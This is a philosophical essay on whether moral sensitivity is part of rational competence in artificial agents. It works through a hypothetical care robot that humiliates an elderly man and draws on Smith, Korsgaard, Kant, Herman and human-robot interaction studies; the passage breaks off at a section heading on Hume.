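# Rational competence and moral sensitivity in artificial agents

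## What it means to reason well and to notice what matters morally

An artificial agent is a manufactured system, such as a robot or a software assistant, that acts to achieve its aims. It can hold true beliefs, draw valid inferences and choose efficient means, and still do something a considerate person would never consider. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a failure of rationality or of some other capacity, and engineers who want to prevent it need to know which capacity their system lacks.

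A hypothetical care robot works in the home of an elderly man. Its records show that a tablet is due at four o'clock, and its sensors place the man in his armchair, within earshot. At four, while a visitor is sitting next to him, the robot announces aloud that it is time for his incontinence medicine. Every inference the robot drew was correct, and the reminder worked, but the robot also humiliated the man in front of his guest.

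Researchers in machine ethics already simulate robots similar to this one. In the "Medication Dilemma" of *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024), a resident snoozes a reminder and then acknowledges it, but the robot detects that he has not taken the medicine. Its options include reporting him at once to an offsite care worker and offering him another reminder. The dilemma's designers identified his autonomy and his wellbeing as the competing considerations in advance, whereas nobody has told the robot in the armchair case that there is anything to consider.

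At least four different faults could produce the same announcement.

- The robot misses the listener: it does not register that the visitor can hear.
- The robot misses the humiliation: it registers the visitor, but not that the announcement humiliates the man.
- The robot discounts the humiliation: it represents the humiliation and gives it no weight.
- The robot fails to follow through: it gives the humiliation enough weight to favour a private reminder, and makes the announcement anyway.

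Only the robot that fails to notice the listener has plainly mishandled information. Whether the visitor can hear depends on distance, loudness and how good his hearing is, and a camera and a microphone can more or less establish that. But whether the robot reasoned badly depends on what information reached it. The philosopher John Broome imagines Lois, who has a piece of fish that, unknown to her, contains salmonella. The salmonella is a decisive reason not to eat the fish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) sets out Broome's view that Lois cannot be irrational for failing to respond to a reason of which she is entirely unaware. If the robot's camera caught the visitor and its software drew no conclusion, the robot mishandled evidence it had. If no sensor covered the visitor's chair, the robot is in Lois's position, and whoever installed it is responsible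 for the failure.

Engineers can fix this fault without fixing the others. In *For You, Not for Everyone* (Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven, 2026), 40 people took a short Japanese lesson with a robot tutor, and a bystander walked in partway through. The tutor then made two scripted rude remarks, one of them about pronunciation "butchered like that". For half the learners, it spoke the remarks aloud. For the other half, it scanned the room with its camera, detected the bystander, turned its body and screen away from him and displayed the remarks silently. Learners rated the discreet tutor much higher for privacy awareness (5.84 against 3.36 on a seven-point scale) and higher for social competence (4.85 against 3.53). They also reported less embarrassment with it on average (2.75 against 3.85), but with 20 people in each group and no random assignment, the difference was inconclusive. Some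 learners who received the remarks privately still called them rude. One wrote that the robot "doesn't want to embarrass the participant", although its program consisted of a person detector and a scripted switch from speech to screen.

### Why missing the humiliation is a disputed kind of error

"The announcement humiliates him" can be read as a prediction that the man will feel embarrassed. If so, the robot has made an ordinary mistake about someone's state of mind, the kind that more data about people might correct.

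Predicting what people would want a robot to disclose is harder than it looks. *What should a robot disclose about me?* (Dietrich, Krüger and Weisswange, 2023) reports a study in which 155 people read scenes where a home robot talks to a visitor about its older owner, David. In one scene, a planned meeting clashes with David's urologist appointment; in another, he cannot find his blood pressure medication. Across all the scenes, participants chose to have the robot state the matter outright in 21% of answers, put it in vaguer terms in 44%, use a facial expression or symbol in 18% and keep quiet in 17%. They allowed more disclosure to family than to friends or slight acquaintances. They later ranked health as the most sensitive kind of information, yet in the scenes they had let the robot disclose it more freely than David's activities or emotions. A robot that worked from a fixed list of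 sensitive topics would have misjudged which of these they were more willing to share. The findings have limits because most participants were under 30 and disclosure could do David some good in every scene, unlike telling a visitor what a man's tablet is for when this does him no good.

Consent does not settle the matter either, because the man may have agreed to spoken reminders when he was always alone at four o'clock. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) lists visiting family among the things that complicate ongoing consent. It also distinguishes control over personal data from "contextual privacy", which means respecting the social norms of places such as bedrooms, bathrooms and shared lounges.

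But "humiliates" predicts a feeling and also implies that something counts against making the announcement. Philosophers disagree about what the robot has missed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason*, realists about practical reason hold that facts about what we have reason to do are prior to our deliberations and independent of them. For a realist, the robot has missed a fact that a better microphone would not have supplied. Expressivists hold that a judgement about what one ought to do expresses a desire, a sentiment or a plan and does not report a fact. For an expressivist, a robot that correctly predicts the man's blush and the visitor's discomfort has all the information there is but lacks an attitude. Others compare the lapse to a failure of trained perception, like not hearing a wrong note. Calling the lapse an error in handling information therefore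 means taking a side on what moral judgements are.

The same dispute applies to the robot that discounts the humiliation. Its predictions are complete, but it compares "announce now" with "wait until the visitor leaves" only by the chance that the man takes his tablet on time, ignoring his embarrassment. People do this too. Jordan (2007), in *Taking the First Step Toward a Moral Action*, retells the story of a recall coordinator at Ford in the 1970s who reviewed the evidence on the Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank ruptured in rear collisions. The evidence was ample and included detailed photographs of a burnt-out car in which several people had died, but he voted against a recall. He later wrote that the job involved a "muting of emotion" and that thinking about people's lives had become removed and dispassionate.

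In people, failing to act on one's own judgment is traditionally called akrasia, or weakness of will. For example, someone judges that she should go back to work but reads her mystery novel for another hour. Philosophers who accept that this can happen usually count it as a central form of practical irrationality, and it involves no missing information. The nearest equivalent in a robot may be a speech module that plays a scheduled announcement regardless of the planning software's output, but it is not obvious that "weakness of will" describes this better than "bug" does.

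### Three senses of rational competence

In the theoretical sense, rational competence is the ability to form beliefs that fit the evidence and to infer correctly from them. The robot uses this ability when it concludes that the man can hear it.

Instrumental rationality is the ability to choose effective means to one's aims, whatever those aims are. In decision theory, a rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability given that action. Suppose a robot has to remind someone to take a tablet, and doing so in front of a visitor would humiliate them. The robot puts the chance of an on-time tablet at 0.95 if it announces the reminder now and 0.85 if it waits for the visitor to leave. If an on-time tablet is worth 1 and a late one 0, announcing scores higher, so the robot announces.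 If we subtract *h* for the humiliation, announcing scores 0.95 − *h*, and waiting is better when *h* exceeds 0.10. A robot that ignores the humiliation sets *h* at zero. Its arithmetic is correct, but the rule to maximise expected utility doesn't determine what *h* should be.

Substantive rationality is more demanding. It requires responding correctly to the reasons there are, including reasons to have some aims and not others. Someone who gambles her life savings on a horse race may have beliefs, aims and plans that all fit together and still be irrational in this sense, because she has strong reasons not to gamble. By the same standard, a robot with *h* at zero has made a mistake if the man's humiliation really is a reason.

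Some philosophers refuse to call substantive rationality a kind of rationality. They reserve the word for structural rationality, which is coherence among one's own mental states. One of their arguments uses the case of Lois and her fish. Whether someone is rational depends only on her mind, but her reasons can change while her mind stays the same, so being rational cannot consist in responding correctly to reasons. Defenders of substantive rationality answer that it requires responding only to the reasons that an agent's evidence makes available. In *Which Reasons?*, Fogal and Worsnip (2021) also think that an evidence-relative notion of reasons is the most promising one for substantive rationality, although they find it hard to make precise. They deny that structural rationality is responsiveness to reasons of any kind. The disagreement may be partly about the word "rationality", since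 those who withhold it do not deny that there is such a thing as what one's reasons, on balance, support, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on structural rationality points out.

### Recognising a reason and acting on it

The best-known account of responding to reasons comes from the theory of moral responsibility. In *Responsibility and Control*, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza ask what kind of control a person needs over an action before others can fairly hold her responsible for it. Their answer focuses on the "mechanism" that produces the action, roughly the process of deliberation or habit behind it. They divide the mechanism's responsiveness to reasons into receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the capacity to turn recognised reasons into choices and conduct.

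Fischer and Ravizza set a higher standard for receptivity than for reactivity. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, explain it with a concert ticket. Suppose you buy one for $50. We can test whether you were receptive to reasons by keeping your way of deciding fixed and varying the price. If you would have seen that $5 million was too much, you can recognise at least one sufficient reason not to buy. But if you would also have seen nothing wrong with $6 million, something is badly wrong, because the reasons you can recognise have to form an understandable pattern. Reactivity requires only one possible situation in which the same mechanism operates and the agent recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise and acts on it. Fischer and Ravizza justify this low standard by claiming that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to any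 reason to do otherwise can react to all of them. Many commentators have rejected that claim, and Fischer has since argued that the theory can do without it.

The test is quite easy to apply to a robot. The software stays fixed while the scene changes so that, for example, the dose is wrong, the man is asleep, the visitor is his doctor, or the medicine is for hay fever. The pattern of changes in the robot's behaviour is evidence of which reasons it can recognise, but it does not show whether the robot is responsible for anything.

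The theory requires a mechanism that is regularly receptive to reasons, "some of which are moral reasons", and at least weakly reactive to them. Todd and Tognazzini object that an agent can meet this condition and still be blind to the one reason that matters. Their example is Tony, who slaps you to amuse a friend. Tony recognises other people's pain as a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably cannot recognise your pain as a reason not to slap you. Since one could reply that nobody can be blind in so arbitrary a way, they revise the case so that Tony is blind to all reasons that concern pain but recognises every other kind. He still seems to satisfy the theory, and it still seems unfair to blame him when pain was the only reason to hold back.

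The robot that discounts the humiliation resembles the rebuilt Tony, who may know that slaps hurt but cannot see that the hurt counts against slapping. Receptivity includes seeing that such a fact is a reason, so the robot fails to recognise a reason even if all its relevant predictions are right. It may still respond very well to overdoses, falls and locked doors, some of which also raise moral reasons, but this does not guarantee that it will respond well to humiliation.

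### Moral sensitivity in Rest's model

In the 1980s, the American psychologist James Rest proposed that moral action has four components. Moral sensitivity is awareness of how one's actions affect others and of what one could do. Moral judgement is deciding which of those possible actions is right. Moral motivation is putting moral values ahead of competing ones, and moral character is the strength and skill to carry out the decision. The components follow a logical order, but Rest and his colleagues denied that they occur in a fixed sequence, and each can influence the others.

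The robot that fails to follow through fits under character, and the robots that miss the listener or the humiliation fit under sensitivity. Whether the robot that discounts the humiliation also fits under sensitivity depends on the definition, and Jordan found three in the literature. Some researchers define sensitivity as only recognising a moral issue, which would make this robot sensitive and put its fault in judgement or motivation. Others also require ascribing importance to the issue, which would make the robot insensitive. Rest combined recognition with an emotional response, because he thought that no moral cognition was wholly without feeling. A robot without feelings would therefore lack moral sensitivity on his definition, whatever it recognised.

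*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026), which tests language models for moral sensitivity, defines it as the ability to identify the morally relevant features of a situation and use them as the basis for action. A morally relevant feature is a fact that counts morally for or against an action. The definition neither requires nor rules out feeling, which makes it suitable for discussing machines. It also implies that an agent that notices a morally relevant feature but gives it no weight is insensitive to it, because the agent does not use that feature as a basis for action.

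Moral sensitivity and moral judgement are at least partly separate in people. In one of the oldest tests of sensitivity, dental students observe a consultation, take the dentist's role and say what they would recommend and why. Raters then score how many ethical issues each student noticed. Among first-year students, the scores correlated moderately with a standard test of moral judgement (r = 0.51). Among third-year students, the correlation was 0.24 and not statistically significant.

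### Building the capacity into a machine

An artificial moral agent is an artificial system built to make moral decisions and act on them without a person deciding each case. This engineering definition requires less than the philosophical one. Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, ties moral agency to accountability, which requires free choice and knowledge of right and wrong. He thinks it reasonable to suppose that both require consciousness. In his account, knowing right from wrong includes being able to identify the facts that make one moral rule relevant and another irrelevant. A care robot could use that ability whether or not it is conscious.

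In top-down design, designers program moral principles into the system, such as a rule against naming a medicine's purpose when a third person can hear. In bottom-up design, the system learns from examples or feedback, such as recordings of how good nurses give reminders. The discreet tutor that Nilgar and colleagues built is a very small-scale example of top-down design. The researchers noticed that an overheard criticism might hurt, and they programmed the robot to act on that conclusion. A bottom-up system has to identify the relevant feature itself, and may instead learn a different feature that happened to occur with it in the examples.

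### Three ways in which moral responsiveness could depend on rationality

People who say that responsiveness to moral reasons depends on rational competence may mean any of three things.

- Rational competence is necessary for moral responsiveness: nothing has the second without the first.
- Rational competence is sufficient for moral responsiveness: whatever has the first has the second.
- Rational competence has moral responsiveness as a part: responding to moral reasons is some of what being rational consists in.

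If moral responsiveness is part of rational competence, then full rational competence is sufficient for it. The converse does not hold, since every highly capable system might just happen to pick up moral responsiveness from the human writing it learned from. And even if moral responsiveness is part of rational competence, an agent can have it without full competence. For example, a child who is hopeless at planning may see at once that his grandfather is mortified.

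That child also shows why the necessity claim should not be overstated. Moral responsiveness cannot require rational competence in every area, but it plausibly requires enough competence about the matter at hand. To spare the man in the armchair humiliation for the right reason, the robot has to notice the visitor, infer that he will hear the reminder, infer what he will learn from it, and find a way to give the reminder without revealing this to him. If any of these steps is missing, the robot either doesn't recognize that the man would be humiliated or doesn't act to prevent it. People who disagree about much else accept this.

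One can accept this claim and reject the other two. The robot with *h* at zero completes the steps of belief and inference and chooses the most effective means to its aim of an on-time tablet. It is rationally competent in the theoretical and instrumental senses, but the humiliation does not move it. If such a robot is possible, competence in those senses is not sufficient for moral responsiveness and does not include it. Way (2012), in *Rationality, instrumental*, draws a similar conclusion about people, that if instrumental rationality is all there is to practical rationality, it is not always rational to be moral.

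Someone who holds the part claim will answer that the example uses too thin a notion of rationality. In the substantive sense, the robot is not fully rational, because the man's humiliation is a reason that the robot ignores despite having the evidence for it. This answer works only if the humiliation is a reason for the robot, given the aims it has. Internalists about reasons think that an agent has a reason to do something only if doing it would serve some motivation the agent already has. They can accept the substantive sense and still find no mistake in a robot whose only aim is to give tablets on time. Externalists think that features of the situation can give an agent reasons whatever it already wants, so on their view the man's humiliation can be a reason for the robot even though none of its aims is about him.

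## The view that being moral is part of being rational

Moral rationalists hold that moral requirements are requirements of reason, and that they bind an agent whatever it wants. If they are right, the man's humiliation is a reason even for the care robot with *h* at zero. This matches how people criticise one another. If colleagues criticise a nurse for shaming a patient, they don't withdraw the criticism when they learn that she has never cared about patients' feelings. But rationalists need an argument that doesn't assume such reasons exist. Michael Smith has tried to supply one by starting from what a fully rational agent would want, and Christine Korsgaard by starting from what it takes to act at all.

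### Smith's argument from full rationality

Smith published his argument in *The Moral Problem* in 1994. Noordhof (1999) rejects it in *Moral requirements are still not rational requirements*, after setting it out roughly as follows.

1. If morality requires agents to do something, we can legitimately expect them to do it.
2. We can legitimately expect this only if reason requires it of every agent.
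3. If reason requires it of every agent, those agents have a reason to do it.
4. So if morality requires agents to do something, they have a reason to do it.

"Expect" here means believing that they will do it, not just that they should. Most of the dispute is about step 2. Smith defends it by arguing that when two people disagree about an objective matter, at least one of them is open to rational criticism. Moral judgements purport to be about objective matters, so he infers that reason requires us to get them right. He adds that a practically rational person who judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it, so reason requires the motivation as well as the judgement.

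The link between judgement and motivation is controversial, and Smith defends it with an argument about good people. Suppose a good person comes to believe that friendship matters more than success at work, and her priorities shift accordingly. If judgement alone cannot motivate her, Smith thinks his opponents must explain the shift by a standing desire to do whatever is right. He calls that a kind of fetishism, since a good person cares about her friends and not only about being moral. Noordhof replies that she may instead be disposed, by nature or upbringing, to form new desires as her values change.

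Noordhof finds two gaps in the case for step 2. First, a person who makes a false moral judgement may be open to rational criticism, but it does not follow that a person who makes no moral judgement is. The robot that misses the humiliation never judges whether the announcement is acceptable, so it has made no false judgement to criticise. Second, our expectations of one another could rest on something other than rationality, such as desires that human beings normally share because of their biology or upbringing. A care robot has no such biology and perhaps no such upbringing. If Noordhof is right, we can infer little about what an intelligent machine would do from our confidence that an intelligent person would spare the man.

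Smith's account of what a reason is also makes his conclusion attractive, even to someone unsure about the argument from expectation. On this account, an agent has a reason to do something if she would want to do it were she fully rational. *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (Sobel, 1999) collects Smith's conditions for full rationality, none of which is stated in moral terms. The agent has no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones. She imagines her options adequately, makes no mistakes about means and ends, isn't depressed or apathetic, and wants her desires as a whole to be coherent and justified.

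The fully rational version of the agent is an adviser rather than a model to copy. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, imagines someone who cares only about pleasure. An apple would give him more pleasure in the long run than a chocolate, but he can resist the chocolate only by a painful effort. His ideal self would eat the apple without a struggle, but if the effort hurts him enough, his ideal self would want him to have the chocolate. Similarly, an ideal care robot might murmur the reminder in the man's ear, but if the actual robot's speaker has only one volume, its ideal counterpart would want it to wait until the visitor has gone.

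On the account so far, fully rational versions of different agents might want different things, and whether the man's humiliation counted as a reason would depend on what each agent wanted to begin with. In 1994 Smith therefore claimed that there are reasons only if all possible fully rational agents would converge on the same desires. If everyone who actually exists happened to want only pleasure, their agreement would be an accident and could not make morality objective.

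Smith reconciles differences in taste with convergence among rational agents by treating a preference as part of an agent's circumstances. Someone who drinks beer can agree that if he preferred wine, he would have a reason to go to the wine bar. Rational agents could likewise all agree that the robot may speak up about a man's tablets in front of his guests if he would not mind them hearing. Cruelty is different. Sobel cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it in a situation where he likes it, whereas he wants himself not to be cruel even in a situation where he would want to be. Convergence would require rational agents to share all such ideals. Sobel thinks these would have to include personal ones, such as always dressing fashionably, that people who hold them don't regard as rationally compulsory.

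Smith expected moral argument to produce the agreement. Reasoners would adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fitted together, dropping convictions that gained no support. They would end up with the same beliefs about what is desirable, and their desires would follow those beliefs. Smith now concedes that this fails. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each examine the other's premises and find satisfactory grounds for rejecting them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, and Shcanlon a contractualist, who judges acts by principles that people could agree on. One of them may have started from bad premises, but we could tell which only if we already knew what was desirable, which the convergence of ideal reasoners was supposed to establish.

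### Smith's second attempt

His replacement starts from the idea that some kinds of thing have a built-in standard. A parasite lives off a host, so a better parasite is one that does this more successfully. Agents are things that form beliefs about means and use them to satisfy their desires, and they too can do this well or badly. According to Smith, an ideal agent does what it has most reason to do, and would still do so if circumstances changed. Being ideal therefore includes having whatever an agent needs to be robust in this way.

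An ideal agent first needs self-control. Of two otherwise identical agents, the one who can resist temptation will do what he has most reason to do in more situations. What an agent wants now may also lead him to wreck what he will want later, so an ideal agent wants his future self to keep its abilities and wants not to interfere with that self's projects. Other agents can also obstruct him. Smith proposes that ideal agents live among other ideal agents, and that each of them wants everyone to have the abilities that agency requires and wants not to interfere with anyone's use of them. He calls these the desires to help and not to interfere. Since every ideal agent has them, they give every agent capable of having reasons a reason to help and a reason not to interfere, whatever else that agent wants.

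Both reasons apply in the armchair case. The tablet helps the man keep his abilities, and the announcement interferes with his wish that the visitor not know what the tablet is for. A robot that counts only the tablet has missed a reason. But Smith admits that his argument leaves the content and weight of these reasons extremely vague, and he expects people to settle much of the detail by agreeing on social rules. In the earlier arithmetic, waiting was better if *h* exceeded 0.10. Smith's theory rules out an *h* of zero, but it doesn't determine whether *h* is 0.05, at which the robot still makes the announcement, or 0.15, at which it waits.

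### Korsgaard's argument from the structure of agency

Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, begins with reflection, a person's ability to step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. Once she has asked, she needs a reason, and the strength of the impulse does not give her one. She finds a reason in some description under which she values herself, such as being a nurse or someone's friend. A nurse who thinks "I can't say that in front of his guest, I'm his nurse" relies on such a description.

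But she could have had a different job, so she can also ask why being a nurse should matter to her. Korsgaard answers that a reflective being has to value itself under some description, or it would have no reasons at all. That need comes from our reflective nature, which Korsgaard calls our humanity. Korsgaard concludes that "you must value your own humanity if you are to act at all," because anyone who treats anything as a reason is already committed to valuing the humanity that makes it one.

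Korsgaard also presents the thought as a regress, which Ridge quotes and examines in *Why Must We Treat Humanity with Respect?* We ask what makes a thing good, then what makes that condition good, and continue until we reach something whose goodness depends on nothing else. In the man's case, the reminder is good because the tablet is, the tablet is good because it serves his health and comfort, and those are good because he has reason to choose them. For her, the regress ends with the power of rational choice, which has to be valuable in itself. A robot that promotes his comfort but treats his wishes as worthless would undermine what made his comfort worth promoting.

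Her later book *Self-Constitution* ties morality even more closely to action. *Practical reason and the unity of agency*, a critical notice of the book, reports her view that to act is to make yourself the cause of some end. Being the cause of the end requires taking some suitable means to it, which corresponds to Kant's hypothetical imperative. The cause must also be you, and not merely some impulse operating in you, which corresponds to his categorical imperative, the command to act only on principles that you could will as laws for everyone. In *How We Can Be Free*, Korsgaard argues that conforming to both imperatives is part of what acting is. It would follow that nobody can accept the authority of means-end reasoning and regard morality as optional.

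Korsgaard claims that an agent cannot will something for this occasion only, with no implication for any other, because nothing would then distinguish the agent from the impulse of the moment. The critical notice questions whether this is enough to give the categorical imperative its authority. It also questions how Korsgaard can explain bad action. If conforming to the moral law is part of acting, a person who deliberately humiliates someone seems not to have acted. Korsgaard answers that action, like building, comes in degrees: a house with a leaking roof is defective, but it is still a house.

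Korsgaard extends the argument from one's own humanity to other people's by claiming that reasons are public by nature. She argues that if you torment a stranger and he asks how you would like it if someone did that to you, you cannot hear his words as mere noise, and in understanding them you acknowledge that he has given you a reason. Someone who doubts this can agree that she must value her own power of choice and still ask why she must value the stranger's.

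### Robots as rational agents

Kant addressed the moral law to all rational beings, not only to humans. A Kantian therefore cannot exclude robots from morality because of what they are made of. For a Kantian, the answer to the title question of Laszlo Versenyi's "Can Robots Be Moral?" (1974) depends on whether robots can be rational in the required sense.

Joseph Nadeau went further and claimed that only androids can be ethical. As Sullins summarises his argument in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, an action is free only if it rests on reasons that the agent has fully thought out. Only an agent that runs on a strictly logical theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from premises by formal rules, meets that standard. Human brains contain no such prover, so Nadeau concluded that robots built this way would be the first truly moral agents on earth. Yet a theorem prover can validly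 derive "announce the medicine now" from the premises that the tablet is due, that the man is within earshot and that the robot must announce any tablet that is due. The robot can think its reasons through in this sense and still lack a premise about the visitor.

*Do androids dream of normative endorsement?* (Podschwadek, 2017) gives a more detailed model. In its example, MU14, a maintenance robot at a military site, has a built-in taser and finds a doorway blocked by Frank, a large, slightly drunk colleague who refuses to move. MU14 believes that tasering Frank would clear the doorway (A) and that tasering him in these circumstances is morally impermissible (B). A third belief, that it is good to accept B as a valid verdict on A (C), makes MU14 a morally autonomous agent. A robot that spared Frank only because it feared dismantling would behave correctly without endorsing the rule. Podschwadek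 leaves open whether the robot is conscious and allows that some further state may be needed to turn the beliefs into motivation.

For the care robot, belief A is that an announcement will get the person to take the tablet, and belief B is that announcing the tablet's purpose in front of a guest is wrong. A robot that doesn't notice the humiliation never forms B. A robot that notices the humiliation but discounts it might store B as a rule that local people follow, and lack C.

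Podschwadek takes everyday social morality as his standard and stays neutral about its foundations, without defending Smith or Korsgaard. He thinks rational reflection might lead a robot away from morality, because moral rules are incomplete and sometimes conflict. A robot with good cognitive abilities might notice this quickly and stop treating the rules as guides, either only when they conflict with other considerations or altogether. Rationalists have a good answer to the possibility that it would abandon all the rules. A robot would be reasoning badly if it concluded from gaps in the rules that it had no reason to spare Frank. Conflicting rules do have to be revised, but a careful reasoner would drop only the rule that caused the conflict.

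Manufacturers might prefer to prevent such reflection. In Podschwadek's view, a robot that cannot question its moral rules might be safe, but it could no more deserve praise than a sharp knife could. Ryan Tonkens raised a related difficulty for Kantian designers in "A Challenge for Machine Ethics" (2009). Kantian morality requires agents to be free and forbids treating them merely as means. A machine without freedom would therefore not be a Kantian agent, and a machine that was one would have grounds to condemn having been made as somebody's tool.

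Rationalists also disagree about which machines have reasons. Smith counts sharks and infants as agents because desires and beliefs about means explain what they do. But he denies that they have reasons that could justify or condemn what they do, since they cannot grasp that failing to act on a reason would leave them open to criticism. On this view, a simple reminder robot is also an agent without such reasons. Korsgaard would ask whether the robot can step back from its scheduled tasks and consider whether to carry them out. If it cannot, the reminder it gives is something that happens in the robot and is not fully its own act.

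If the care robot is sophisticated enough to have reasons, the rationalist can explain all four versions of its failure as shortfalls in rationality, though of different kinds. A robot that doesn't notice the listener lacks a relevant true belief, so it falls short of Smith's ideal even if no sensor covered the visitor's chair. Smith notes that an agent can be open to reasoned criticism in this sense without being what people ordinarily call irrational. Noordhof suggests the word "sagacity" for knowing all the relevant truths and deliberating well, and reserves full rationality for beliefs that one can fairly be criticised for having or lacking. By his standard, a robot that misses the humiliation because it cannot detect such things lacks sagacity but may be perfectly rational.

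The robot that discounts the humiliation is the rationalist's central case. It has missed a reason, and Smith and Korsgaard would both deny that it is fully rational.

The robot that fails to follow through lacks self-control, which even Smith's opponents can recognise as a defect. Smith's own example of self-control is surprisingly mechanical. An agent pinches himself whenever he notices that he is not going to do what he believes he should, and the pain makes him do it. Smith allows that the pinch could be a mere reflex. An interlock that silences the speech module whenever the planning software has selected the option of waiting would do much the same job.

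### The coherent Caligula

In "Morality as Consistency in Living" (1999), a discussion of Korsgaard's lectures, Gibbard imagined a Caligula whose overriding aim is to make other people suffer. He is well informed, his desires fit together, and he makes no mistakes about means. Sharon Street took up the example in 2009 in a defence of what she calls ideally coherent eccentrics. The example raises the question of whether cruelty by itself is ever a failure of reason. It has to be imaginary because the historical emperor was erratic and badly informed, and real people with cruel aims, including psychopaths, usually have other defects of reasoning.

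A rationalist who holds that being moral is part of being rational has to explain which requirement of rationality Caligula violates. Sobel notes that one could count people as having deliberated properly only if they reached certain approved conclusions. Caligula would then be irrational by definition, and the rationalist's claim would tell us only what we had already put into the word "rational". Smith's 1994 claim was interesting because he described good deliberation without specifying its conclusions. But Caligula can satisfy that description, because the aim of causing as much suffering as possible is general and he can organise his whole life around it.

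On Smith's 1994 view, there are reasons only where all possible fully rational agents agree. If so, one possible Caligula who is fully rational and still doesn't object to torture would mean that nobody, not even his victims, has a reason to prevent it. Sobel finds it hard to see why anyone should accept this. Someone's rationally optional projects seem to give her reasons even if other people's projects differ, just as her liking for chocolate ice cream gives her a reason to choose it.

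Smith's second theory offers a better reply. Caligula's success is fragile, because he can pursue his aim only while he dominates everyone who would stop him. The real emperor reigned for less than four years before officers of his own guard killed him. On this account, Caligula falls short as an agent by a standard defined without reference to morality.

However, Caligula would gain security from other people's restraint towards him. His own restraint towards them adds nothing to his security unless it affects theirs, and an agent who was powerful enough, or well enough hidden, would not need to offer it. Smith answers this by making ideality a standard for agents as a kind, so that if a desire not to interfere is part of what makes other agents ideal, it is part of what makes Caligula ideal too. This avoids the circular definition that Sobel warned about, but it relies on judging each agent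 by how well a whole community of such agents would function, and Caligula can reasonably ask why he should judge himself that way. Smith leaves for another occasion the argument that his conception of an ideal agent is the best one.

Korsgaard would reply that Caligula values his own power of choice and so must also value that of his victims. Her argument depends on whether reasons are public in the way she claims. Gibbard doubts that consistency requires Caligula to value his victims' agency, since he can value his own and despise theirs without contradiction. Street accepts that a perfectly coherent Caligula would have most reason to torture, a conclusion many people find intolerable.

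A rationalist can use "rational" in the substantive sense and say that other people's suffering is a reason for everybody, but must then defend that claim separately, because it does not follow from the coherence of an agent's mind. Similarly, an engineer cannot infer from a robot's competence at planning that it will care about people's suffering. The orthogonality thesis makes the more general claim that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal.

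### Two maxims for the care robot

Someone who accepts Kant's moral law still has to apply it to particular actions. Kant's test applies to maxims, which state what an agent will do, in what circumstances and for what purpose. The agent imagines a world in which everyone acts on the maxim and checks for two kinds of contradiction. In the first, the maxim would defeat itself. If everyone in need of money made false promises to repay it, nobody would believe such promises, so making one would not get anyone a loan. In the second, the world is possible but no rational agent could will it. Kant's example is a world where nobody helps anyone, which an agent who may need help cannot consistently will.

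The robot could describe its plan in at least two ways.

- *Without the visitor:* "When a tablet is due and the patient can hear me, I will announce its name and purpose aloud, so that he takes it on time."
- *With the visitor:* "When a tablet is due for a condition that the patient would be ashamed to have known, and a visitor can hear me, I will announce its name and purpose aloud, so that he takes it on time."

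The maxim without the visitor seems to pass. Announcements would still work if every carer made them, and nothing in the description gives anyone a reason to object. One could reply that a universal practice would include afternoons with visitors, and that anyone who pictured those would refuse to will it. But the practice would also include afternoons when it is raining or the cat is asleep, and only someone who already knows that being overheard matters would think to check the ones with visitors.

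The maxim that mentions the visitor does not defeat itself either, since the man can take his tablet on time even if he is embarrassed. If the practice became general, patients might mute their robots and the reminders would then fail, but the man would be wronged even if he could not reach the switch. The maxim fails the second check, because anyone may come to need help with intimate matters, and a person who might depend on a carer's discretion cannot will that carers never show any.

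That reasoning works for a human carer. But a robot will never need the tablet and has nothing to be ashamed of, so if it asks what it could will given its own needs, it may find no contradiction in either maxim. To get the right answer, it has to ask what a rational being in the man's position could will, which requires understanding how exposure can hurt him. Merely mentioning the visitor isn't enough, because a maxim about "a visitor in a green coat" leaves out why the visitor's presence matters and would pass as easily as the one without a visitor.

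Barbara Herman pointed out in *The Practice of Moral Judgment* (1993) that Kant's test can only be applied to a description that already picks out the morally relevant features, and that the test does not supply this description. An agent therefore needs moral sensitivity before it starts to reason. Herman argued that agents rely on rules of moral salience, which people learn as they grow up and use to recognize what in a situation calls for moral attention. Someone who knows that overheard medical details can shame a person will form the second maxim. The robot that misses the humiliation forms the first, tests it without error and makes the announcement, which the test appears to permit.

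Thomas Powers came across a version of this problem in "Prospects for a Kantian Machine" (2006), where he explored treating the universal-law test as a formal procedure that a machine could use to sort maxims into forbidden, permissible and obligatory. Checking only for consistency proved inadequate, and he considered adding the common-sense background knowledge that people bring to practical reasoning. Some of the knowledge that would have to be added is the kind Herman describes. If the robot's language has no term for "can overhear something private", the robot cannot express the second maxim, however good its logic is.

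Smith's conditions do not fill the gap. They require a fully rational agent to have all the relevant true beliefs, but they don't specify which truths are relevant, and that is the whole difficulty in the armchair case. Noordhof, following the philosopher John McDowell, also points out that reason does not require an agent to collect every truth.

Herman's own position suggests a better reply, because she remained a Kantian. In her account, the rules of moral salience express what it means in practice to treat people as ends in themselves, and we can criticise and revise them on that basis, so they are not arbitrary local customs. If so, the humiliation can still be a requirement-giving reason for every rational agent, and recognising it can still be part of substantive rationality. But the rationalist has to give up the idea that an agent could acquire this sensitivity just by becoming more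 consistent. If a company improved its care robot's inference and planning, the robot would test its maxims more accurately but could still leave the visitor out of them.

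## The view that rationality about means leaves moral aims open

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume argued that we can find out by reasoning what is true and which actions lead to which results, but that reasoning alone never gives us an aim. Many decision theorists and AI researchers work with a similar picture, in which an agent's aims come from outside its reasoning. If this picture is right, a robot that knows it is humiliating the man in the armchair and gives that no weight has made no mistake in reasoning, though it may be a terrible carer.

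### Hume's argument

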